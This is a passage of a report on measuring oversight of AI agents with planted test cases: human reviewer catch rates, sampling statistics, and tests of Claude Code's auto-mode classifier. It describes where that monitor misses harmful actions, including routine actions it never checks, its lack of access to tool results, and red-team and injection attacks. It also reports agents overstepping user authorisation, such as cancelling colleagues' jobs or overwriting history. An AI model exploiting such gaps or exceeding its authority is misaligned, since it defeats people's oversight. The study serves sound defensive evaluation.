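The other experiment, from November 2026, is more encouraging. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so even an attentive reviewer who sees only the last request has no reason to refuse.

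The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about harmful requests, for 960 decisions in all. The table shows catches and false alarms, with *d′* calculated from the group totals.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | Median time |
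|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

The fullest screens led volunteers to refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, but *d′* also rose, so they seem to have become better at telling the two apart. Most of the gain came from adding information. The last screen contained no new facts and only connected them, for example by stating that the file came from raw invoice rows. Compared with the full log, it reduced approvals of harmful requests by an estimated 7.9 points (95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase) and approvals of harmless requests by an estimated 1.7 points (from a 10.9-point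 reduction to a 7.5-point increase). Hossain and colleagues therefore can't rule out that arranging the facts made no difference.

In the hardest cases, where the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each of the two fullest screens. Decisions with these screens also took more than twice as long as with the short description. A reviewer with a hundred refunds a day has time for this, but a programmer who gets hundreds of prompts might stop reading them.

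Half of the requests were harmful, so the catch rates are probably higher than they would be with the same screens in ordinary work, for the reason the hospital study illustrates. The comparison between screens is more reliable because everyone saw the same share of harmful requests. But a busy reviewer who expects no trouble may not read the extra facts. The shop could test whether a fuller screen helps its reviewer by using one on alternate weeks and planting the same kinds of claims every week.

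### Objections to planting cases

There is some evidence for the objection that planted cases change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites earlier findings that people shift their threshold to avoid mistakes when someone is watching them. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added many extra targets to a search for faint shapes, raising the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, and told participants they had done so. Participants caught more targets but also raised more false alarms than under a scheme in which two people checked each image, with no convincing improvement in sensitivity. In one of the experiments, they searched for 22.8 seconds before reporting that there was no target, up from 13.5.

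The size of the change depends on how many cases the auditor plants. Chen and Howe added 40 percentage points, while planting one improper claim a day at the shop adds about one point. The auditor can also check whether the reviewer starts refusing many more ordinary claims once she hears about the test. If she does, her threshold has moved, and her catch rate from that period is probably higher than it was before.

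An organization may even want planted cases to change how its reviewers perform, as airports do. If it plants cases all year, the catch rate it measures is its actual catch rate, but it can't keep quoting that rate after it stops planting. The benefit of a brief burst of practice is also unlikely to last. Chen and Howe cite findings that the effect of a run of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

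Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every image whether they had been right made them even less willing to report rare targets, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. For a single measurement, the auditor should withhold the results until the end. If the shop keeps planting cases, it could tell the reviewer about the improper claims she missed without confirming every correct approval.

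The method can work even when staff have agreed to it, which weakens another objection, that it deceives them. In the hospital study, all 14 radiologists gave written consent and an ethics board approved the study, yet the planted images still went unrecognised. The shop can likewise tell its reviewer that it will plant claims over the coming months, what it will record and who will see the results. It only has to keep secret which claims are planted.

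Staff may still reasonably worry about how managers will use the scores. Evans and colleagues couldn't control which radiologist saw which image, so they treated the practice as one observer. Each radiologist saw only about eight planted images, too few to judge individuals. A manager who disciplined someone over three misses out of five would be reacting largely to chance. If the shop wants honest results, it should first use them to improve the screen, the workload and the instructions, and reserve consequences for reviewers who do badly on many cases. Airports retrain screeners with low scores, which seems a sensible first step.

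The most practical objection is that reviewers learn to recognise planted cases. They may notice that fake customers never have a purchase history, or that the fakes always arrive on Monday. Look-alikes help if the auditor makes them the same way as the improper claims. A reviewer who refuses whatever looks planted will then refuse the look-alikes too, and the auditor will see this in her false alarm rate. Before the test, the auditor can mix some planted claims with real ones and ask an experienced reviewer from another team to pick out the fakes. If that person does no better than chance, the fakes are probably good enough.

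Recognisable test cases usually make a reviewer look better than she is. A high score is therefore reliable only to the extent that the cases were well disguised, and the auditor should say how she checked this. A low score is harder to dismiss. If the reviewer misses most of the improper claims even though some were obviously fake, the shop can hardly argue that she would have done better with real ones.

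## Testing automated monitors

The refund reviewer never sees the 900 refunds a day that are worth $200 or less. To cover them, the shop could have an automated monitor check every refund before the agent pays it. The auditor can test the monitor with planted cases, much as she tests the human reviewer, but faster, because she can run thousands of cases through a copy of the payment system. The hard part is choosing the cases. Several groups have tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it let through, was 5.7% in one test and 81% in another.

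### How a monitor decides

A monitor receives information about an action, judges how risky the action is and compares that judgement with a threshold. It then allows the action, blocks it or escalates it to someone else. The shop's monitor might read the customer's message and the order history and give each refund a score from 0 to 100. The shop could pay refunds that score below 60, send those from 60 to 90 to the reviewer and refuse the rest. Someone at the shop has to choose these two thresholds. Some monitors answer only yes or no, and instructions such as "block when in doubt" set their threshold.

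Anthropic described the design of auto mode in March 2026. A classifier, which is a language model, checks the agent's actions, except for those that only read information and some routine changes that a developer can review later. To check an action, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive what the agent's tools return, because an outsider may have written that text to manipulate it. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from, such as the number of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

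When Anthropic also showed the classifier the explanations and tool results, it did worse on Anthropic's test cases. When it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested the classifier for Anthropic, describes the same tension in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). A monitor needs enough context to decide, but more context makes it slower, more expensive to run and easier to manipulate.

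The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so oversight again depends on how reliably the user catches unsafe actions.

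*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that review an agent's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it works, or both. Reasoning can reveal a bad plan before any single action looks harmful. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. An auditor who tests a monitor that reads reasoning should therefore also measure its catch rate without the reasoning, to learn how much the monitor depends on it.

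### Thresholds and false alarms

Anthropic's March figures show that a cautious threshold blocks more harmless actions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, while both stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. Anthropic does not say how common harmful actions are.

| Expected results for 100,000 actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
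| Harmful actions blocked, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmful actions allowed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 99,900 | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocked actions that were harmful | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage lets through about ten harmful actions that would otherwise be caught, but it avoids about 8,100 false alarms. This is worthwhile unless a missed harmful action does more than roughly 780 times as much harm as a false alarm. In auto mode a false alarm does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way after one retry, but losing a company's live database could easily do more harm than 780 retries. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

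Even with both stages, five in six alarms are false. With π for the share of actions that are harmful, *s* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

When π is small, there are so many harmless actions that even a tiny *f* produces more alarms than the harmful ones can. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful actions, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 17% to 20%. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a catch rate of 83%, most alarms are false whenever fewer than about one action in 200 is harmful.

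A monitor therefore isn't necessarily poor just because most of its alarms are false. If a person reviews the alarms, though, the 483 in the example would take her about 24 hours at three minutes each. But one in six of the actions she sees would be harmful instead of one in 1,000, which should make the harmful ones easier to notice.

The second stage also makes the monitor better at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability with *d′*, which is about 2.9 for the first stage alone and 3.6 for both stages together. If Anthropic had only raised the first stage's threshold until it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, the formulas suggest it would have caught about 59% of harmful ones, compared with 83% for both stages. The estimate is rough because the catch rates come from only 52 actions.

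The number of alarms, like a reviewer's rejection rate, is poor evidence that oversight works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at the software company Gusto have had a block since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is effective. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so sessions of that length could produce Gusto's figure without any harmful actions.

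Misses are harder to count because they raise no alarm. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes one way to look for them. A quick first screen checks most of the agent activity that OpenAI monitors, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of what passes to a more thorough AI reviewer. If the reviewer found three harmful actions in the sample, the best estimate would be that about 60 had passed the screen in total. That estimate would be too low if the reviewer missed some of the same harmful actions as the screen.

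### Fixed rules and changing models

The PCAOB lets an auditor test a fully automated control once to set a baseline, because the control isn't subject to human fatigue or carelessness. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without testing it again. She has to verify that the program hasn't changed, and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective and continue to be tested.

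This suits the shop's daily cap, because the payment system will still add up each day's refunds and compare the total with $90,000 next year. The PCAOB cautions that even a simple control may depend on data or assumptions that change. For example, a control designed for positive amounts stops working once negative amounts appear in the file.

A monitor that runs on a language model is a much worse fit. The cap checks one number, but customers can describe a damaged coat in many ways, and a good result on 500 messages doesn't establish how the monitor will classify the next one. It may even classify the same message differently on a second run, so COSO's advice to validate the output of generative AI applies to the monitor's output too.

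The monitor itself also changes. The PCAOB considers the shortcut especially effective for purchased software when the program is unlikely to change, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers alter the code. Customers can't alter a monitor that runs on the vendor's computers either, but the vendor can change it at any time. Between March and August, Anthropic gave auto mode's classifier new information, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private destination, and new rules about sensitive data. Anthropic also changed who relies on the classifier. Auto mode began as an option, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default in the terminal on every plan. People who used to approve actions one by one may give it different work than early adopters did.

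A monitor's catch rate can fall even if nobody changes the monitor. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI. They point out that when a developer replaces the model inside an agent, the monitor keeps grading the new agent against the old one until someone updates its rules. Such a decline may be hard to notice. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, reports NIST's finding that no standard method exists for detecting drift in systems whose outputs vary, and that organisations often lack reliable data on which outputs were right.

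The auditor can still use the shortcut for the fixed parts around the model. At the shop, she can check once that every refund reaches the monitor and that any refund scoring above 90 stays unpaid. After that, she can verify each year that nobody has changed the code. But she needs to test the model's judgement again after a significant change to the monitor, the agent or the work.

### Real actions and invented ones

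Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on 52 harmful actions that Claude had attempted in sessions with Anthropic employees. In each case, Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Real actions are strong evidence because nobody had to guess what an agent might do. However, the employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the collection leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a monitor to catch.

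The sample is small, too, with only 52 actions, so the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this collection to tune the first stage and to compare possible inputs for the classifier. A monitor tends to do better on cases its developer used to adjust it, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher than 17%.

Real cases are also useful because they show why a monitor fails. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to solve this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

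Invented cases take less effort, and a tester can make as many as she likes. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. But the test covered only one kind of harm, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier catches others, such as deletions. Invented attempts may also look more suspicious than an agent's honest mistakes.

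### Cases the developer never saw

A developer that sees the test cases can fix the monitor for those cases without improving it on others. An independent tester can prevent this by withholding some cases. Apollo Research did this in a two-week pilot, in which it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats.

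Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment it protects. When Apollo retested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

The miss rate across the shared and held-out attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The shared attacks are weaker evidence because Anthropic had worked on them. If the classifier also originally missed 12% of the held-out attacks, its new miss rate on them was about 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or 7.8%. That is still a clear improvement, and it suggests that Anthropic fixed more than the attacks it had seen.

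The exercise is better evidence that the classifier improved than of how often it misses harmful actions in ordinary work. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use. Apollo also wrote both sets of attacks, so they may resemble each other more than either resembles a real accident. Neither company reports how many attacks there were or whether the improved classifier blocks more harmless actions, so it could have caught more attacks partly by blocking more actions of every kind.

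A second outside test produced a perfect score but little evidence of how well the monitor works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether text from outside sources could trick coding agents into harmful actions. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. Testers can measure a monitor's catch rate only if harmful actions reach it, which is why Apollo inserted them.

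### Harm in ordinary use

Tests with prepared cases can't measure how much harm remains when people use the system, so Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

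Like the 52 actions from employees' sessions, this is evidence about real work. But users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random. Careful users may keep manual approval for work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause, so manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both modes protected equally well. The bias could also go in the opposite direction if people used auto mode for longer and riskier tasks.

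The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and ten of them contained serious harm, all of which the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally harmful. Auto mode sessions might well get flagged more often if they run longer. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total for each mode, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

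Anthropic could have settled much of this when it made auto mode the default in August by switching a random half of the accounts a month early and comparing serious harm per session in the two halves. Random assignment would have averaged out differences between users. The comparison would have measured how much harm the whole arrangement prevents, but not the classifier's catch rate, because harm the classifier blocked and harm the agent never attempted would both be missing from the count.

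### The test with 128 ambiguous requests

The 81% comes from an independent test in spring 2026. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent in auto mode 128 requests that were clear in purpose but vague about what the agent was allowed to act on. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computer cluster. The agent may cancel the user's own job with that number, but not a colleague's job with a similar name.

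The requests covered four kinds of task. Each kind had 32 versions, which differed in how specific the wording was, how many items it could apply to and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which items the agent could change in each version. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model judged whether each action followed the rule, and a person who checked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44.

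| Task | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel old computing jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Delete old stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Delete old branches of code | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restart faulty services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| All tasks | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 harmful actions, or 81% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Over all tasks, it blocked harmful and harmless actions about equally often, so a block was no evidence that an action was harmful. It did better on computing jobs, where it blocked harmful actions more than four times as often as harmless ones.

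Part of the problem was that the classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), because they were of a routine kind that auto mode allows without asking it. Of those 93, 51 were harmful. Such actions may be rarer in ordinary work, because in the test environment the agent sometimes couldn't find the tool it expected and did the job another way. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it did check (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%).

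The classifier's design may explain some of these misses. Distinguishing the user's job from a colleague's often requires knowing who owns each job. That information tends to be in the tool results, which the classifier doesn't read. Anthropic accepted this limit in exchange for protection against manipulation, but the limit weakens detection most on requests like these.

Ji and colleagues also ran the agent on the same requests without any permission checks. It finished 29.7% of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode. With one run per request, that difference of about four tasks could easily be chance. Auto mode improved results only for restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%, or five tasks out of 32. Results were slightly worse for deleting stored files and unchanged for the other two kinds of task.

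The study covers one agent model, four invented kinds of task and the version of auto mode that existed in April. Ji and colleagues call it a stress test and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, while Anthropic collected cases in which an agent accidentally overstepped during ordinary work.

### Why the results differ so much

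| Test of auto mode in 2026 | Harmful cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real actions from employees' sessions (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (April) | 142 | 81% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier checked (April) | 91 | 70% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, before and after improvements (summer) | Not published | 12%, then 7% |
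| Dangerous commands planted for 1,053 testers (summer) | 1,053 | 11% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, but the larger reason is that they used different kinds of harm. A monitor finds it easy to catch a harmful action that looks unlike anything the user wanted, and hard to catch one that differs from a permitted action only in whose file it deletes. The overall miss rate *m* is an average of the miss rates for each kind of harm, weighted by how common that kind is:

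*m* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the share of harmful actions that are of the first kind, and *m*₁ is the miss rate for them. Suppose an organisation faces only two kinds, obvious leaks with a miss rate of 5.7% and ambiguous requests with a miss rate of 81%. The same monitor would miss about 13% of harmful actions overall if nine in ten were obvious leaks, and about 43% if only half were.

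A miss rate from the vendor therefore can't replace a test on the organisation's own cases. At the shop, the auditor could divide improper refunds into three kinds: those for goods that never came back, those for boxes of stones returned in place of goods, and those obtained through messages written to manipulate the agent. She would build planted cases and harmless look-alikes for each kind and report the results separately. If the mix of fraud later changes, she can recalculate the overall miss rate without a new test, as long as the miss rate for each kind stays the same.

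A tester should count every harmful action the agent takes, because a harmful refund that never reaches the monitor is also a miss. Before the test, the tester must also decide when the monitor should step in. Apollo Research asks whether a monitor should block a risky change when the agent introduces it or only when the agent is about to run or publish it. Until that is decided, the same early block could count as a catch or a false alarm. The tester should also withhold some cases from the vendor, who will want to see the misses in order to fix them.

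Some steps of the test for human reviewers matter less for automated monitors. Boredom doesn't affect a monitor, so if it judges each refund separately, the auditor need not spread the cases over 60 days. If it also reads earlier actions, as auto mode's classifier does, she should place each case in a realistic history. She can also run each of the 60 cases ten times to see how consistent the monitor's verdicts are, but the sample is still only 60 cases.

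## How many tests are enough and how long a result lasts

Suppose the auditor plants ten improper refunds in the reviewer's queue and the reviewer refuses all ten. A reviewer who misses one improper refund in five would still do the same 11% of the time (0.8^10), so the auditor needs enough cases to make luck an unlikely explanation. She also has to decide how long she can rely on the result.

### A run without a miss

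Let *p* be the miss rate that the auditor wants to rule out. If the cases are independent of one another, a reviewer with that miss rate catches *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor decides how small this probability has to be, calls it α, and solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = α for *n*:

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. To rule out a miss rate of 5%, the auditor needs −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4 cases, which she rounds up to 59.

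| Miss rate to rule out | Cases without a miss, 90% confidence | Cases without a miss, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

The 95% means that a reviewer who misses 5% or more of improper refunds would pass the test less than one time in 20. It is not the probability that this reviewer's miss rate is below 5%, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test.

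If nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can't rule out a death rate of just under 5%.

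Financial auditors use the same mathematics when they sample paperwork. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large firms and found that the firms' usual assumptions lead to samples of 22 to 59 items for testing a control. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) gives a standard sample of 45 items when auditors expect no failures, based on 90% confidence and a tolerable failure rate of 5%.

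### What one miss does

A single miss weakens the claim considerably. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from the American accounting profession's guide to sampling, gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. One failure raises that rate from 4.9% to 7.7% in a sample of 60 items, and from 1.0% to 1.6% in a sample of 300. If the reviewer misses one of 60 planted refunds, the auditor can still say that the miss rate is below 8%, but not below 5%.

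Even a good reviewer who misses only 1% of improper refunds has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59. The auditor can make the test fairer by planning more cases and allowing a miss or two.

| Planned cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a 5% miss rate | Chance of passing with a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5.0% | 87% |

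All three tests are about equally hard on a poor reviewer, but the longer ones are less likely to fail a good one.

The auditor has to choose the plan before she sees any results. If she starts with 59 cases, finds one miss and then adds 34 more to reach 93, a reviewer with a 5% miss rate has two chances to pass, and the probability of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. GAO tells auditors not to use its standard tables to evaluate a sample enlarged this way, and generally advises against enlarging a sample unless they planned for it. Two firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues said that auditors could double the sample and accept the control if they found no further failures, but another typically doesn't extend its samples because it expects to find more failures.

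A test is worth finishing even after the reviewer has failed it, because the remaining cases help estimate how often the reviewer misses. If auditors can't examine an item and have no suitable alternative, GAO has them count it as a failure. Under that rule, a planted refund at the shop with no recorded decision would count as a miss unless the auditor could find out what happened to it.

### An interval for the catch rate

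Many reviewers will miss several cases, and then the auditor needs a range for the catch rate. If the reviewer catches a share *q* of *n* cases, a good approximation is the Wilson interval:

[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. In Anthropic's experiment, 143 of 1,053 testers refused the planted command, so *q* is 13.6% and the interval runs from 11.6% to 15.8%.

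The fall within sessions, from about 17% to about 5%, is harder to judge without knowing the size of the late group. If two of 40 late testers refused the command, the interval would run from 1% to 17%, and the fall might be due to chance. If 20 of 400 refused it, the interval would run from 3% to 8%, and the fall would be unlikely to be due to chance.

At the shop, a reviewer who catches 48 of 60 planted refunds has a catch rate of 80%, with an interval from 68% to 88%. If management required a catch rate of at least 70%, this result would not quite show that the reviewer meets it. The same catch rate on 240 cases would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%.

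Management should not use the upper end of an interval as a forecast. After 59 catches and no misses, 5% is roughly the highest miss rate that fits the result, not the most likely one, so it would be a mistake to budget for a loss of $7,800 (5% of the $156,000 of improper refunds attempted each year). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper limits to be cautious may backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the test result with whatever else is known.

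One way to do this is to treat earlier knowledge as a few extra test cases. If experience elsewhere suggests that reviewers miss about a fifth of improper refunds, the auditor could add ten imaginary cases with two misses. The estimated miss rate is then 2/69, or 2.9%, and the expected loss is about $4,500. An auditor who tries to assume nothing still has to choose which imaginary cases to add. Two common choices are one miss in two cases and half a miss in one case, which give expected losses of about $2,600 and $1,300.

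### Why samples of past approvals contain so little harm

An auditor could look for 59 improper refunds in the shop's records instead of inventing them. If one request in 200 is improper, she would have to examine about 11,800 requests, which is 118 days of the reviewer's work. At three minutes each, that would take 590 hours. She would also find only the improper refunds she could recognise.

The standard sample of 45 past approvals would probably contain no improper refund, so a reviewer who approves everything would usually pass. That result would be correct for what the sample measures, which is the share of all approvals that are improper. For this reviewer the share is only 0.5%, well below the tolerable 5%. But the sample doesn't measure the catch rate, which is the share of improper requests that the reviewer catches.

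The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, distinguishes the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from the risk that the auditor uses the wrong procedure. A larger sample reduces only the first. In the standard's example, asking customers to confirm their recorded debts to a company can't be relied on to reveal debts the company never recorded.

*Attribute Sampling* (2011), a guide from the US housing department (HUD), has government auditors add items to a sample when it contains none of what they need to test. Planted cases serve the same purpose for a reviewer who rarely sees an improper refund.

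### How quickly to plant the cases

At 100 requests a day and one planted improper refund per 100, the auditor needs 59 working days, or about 12 weeks, to reach 59 cases. Planting two per 100 reduces this to 30 days, but faster planting also makes improper refunds more common than normal. The last column below assumes the auditor adds one harmless look-alike for every improper refund.

| Improper refunds planted per 100 requests | Days to reach 59 | Days to reach 299 | Share of requests that are improper |
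|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 30 | 150 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 12 | 60 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 30 | 8.8% |

People catch a larger share of what they are looking for when it is common, so a six-day test would probably overstate how well the reviewer normally performs. It would also add an hour of work a day and give the reviewer more chances to recognise the fakes.

Expecting trouble may have a similar effect. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a game in which players decided whether to approve an agent's commands. The players presumably expected threats, and they missed about a third of them over 40,000 plays, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the commands planted without warning. The comparison is loose because the people and the commands were different.

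Two planted refunds a day seems a reasonable compromise for the shop, because improper refunds would still be rare. The auditor could check whether the planting rate affects the catch rate by planting one a day for part of the test and two a day for the rest, but this would detect only a large effect. With 30 cases at each rate and a catch rate of about 80%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

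If the shop needs an answer within six weeks, the auditor can also keep to one test case a day and make a weaker claim. A run of 29 cases with no misses rules out a miss rate of 10%. That is more useful than ruling out 5% under conditions the reviewer never meets in normal work.

### Assumptions that often fail

The formulas assume independent cases, but repeated tests of the same thing may not be independent. A test commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks hidden in outside text, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of this kind would be below about 0.4%. If every run of a scenario ends the same way, there are only 72 independent cases, and the limit is about 4%. The true limit is probably between these two figures.

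Human reviewers raise the same problem. Even 1,000 cases given to one person reveal little about that person's colleagues. Suppose the auditor gives *m* cases to each of several reviewers, *N* in total, and wants to know how well such reviewers do in general. The test is then worth roughly this many independent cases:

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the person either catches everything or misses everything. With three reviewers, 20 cases each and a ρ of 0.1, the 60 cases provide as much information as about 21 independent ones. If the reviewers caught every case, the test would rule out miss rates above about 13%, instead of above 5%. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by testing each person once.

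If the shop only wants to know about its current reviewer, differences between reviewers don't matter. But a bad night's sleep can still cause several misses on the same day, and ten fakes made from one template may test only whether the reviewer knows that template. This is another reason to vary the cases and spread them over many days.

Easy cases inflate the result. Suppose 40 of the 59 planted refunds are so clumsy that anyone would refuse them. A perfect score would suggest a miss rate below 5%, but only 19 cases tested the reviewer's skill. Catching all 19 is consistent with a miss rate of almost 15% on the harder refunds. The PCAOB expects auditors to choose samples that represent the whole population, with every item having an opportunity to be selected. Nobody can draw planted cases from the population of future frauds, so the interval accounts only for chance variation in the test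 result, and how closely the cases resemble real fraud can't be calculated.

### Separate results for severity and reviewer

An average can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the shop now has a morning reviewer and an evening reviewer. The auditor plants 60 improper refunds with each, 30 ordinary and 30 severe (above $1,000).

| | Ordinary refunds caught | Severe refunds caught | All refunds caught |
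|---|---|---|---|
| Morning reviewer | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Evening reviewer | 29 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Both | 57 of 60 (95%) | 47 of 60 (78%) | 104 of 120 (87%) |

The overall catch rate of 87% would have given the auditor no reason to investigate, but the evening reviewer misses 12 of 30 severe refunds. The interval for that reviewer's catch rate on severe refunds runs from 42% to 75%, so the misses are very unlikely to be just bad luck. Perhaps the reviewer needs a second database to check large refunds, and it is offline in the evening.

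To avoid this, the auditor divides the cases into groups before the test and sets a requirement for each. For example, she might want to rule out a miss rate of 5% for severe refunds, which takes 59 clean cases, and 10% for ordinary ones, which takes 29, or 88 in all. If she wants a separate answer for each reviewer, she needs 88 cases for each.

Whether she needs a separate answer for each reviewer depends on how similar their work is. GAO lets auditors treat an organisation's offices as one population if the controls belong to one overall system. Auditors first consider how uniform the controls are, whether staff can change them locally, and whether anyone needs a separate conclusion for each office. Two reviewers with the same screen and instructions meet some of these conditions, but people differ in attention and skill. It is safer to test each reviewer separately on severe refunds and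 combine their results only for ordinary ones.

For some actions, no sample is good enough. The PCAOB expects auditors testing a company's figures to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. By analogy, if the shop's agent could make a few $50,000 payments a month, someone should check every one.

Dividing the results into many groups also produces false alarms. If both reviewers really caught 90% of both kinds of refund, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of the four groups had five or more misses out of 30. The auditor should therefore retest a group that looks slightly worse than the others before blaming anyone. Twelve misses in a group, however, would be very unlikely at that catch rate.

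### How long a result holds

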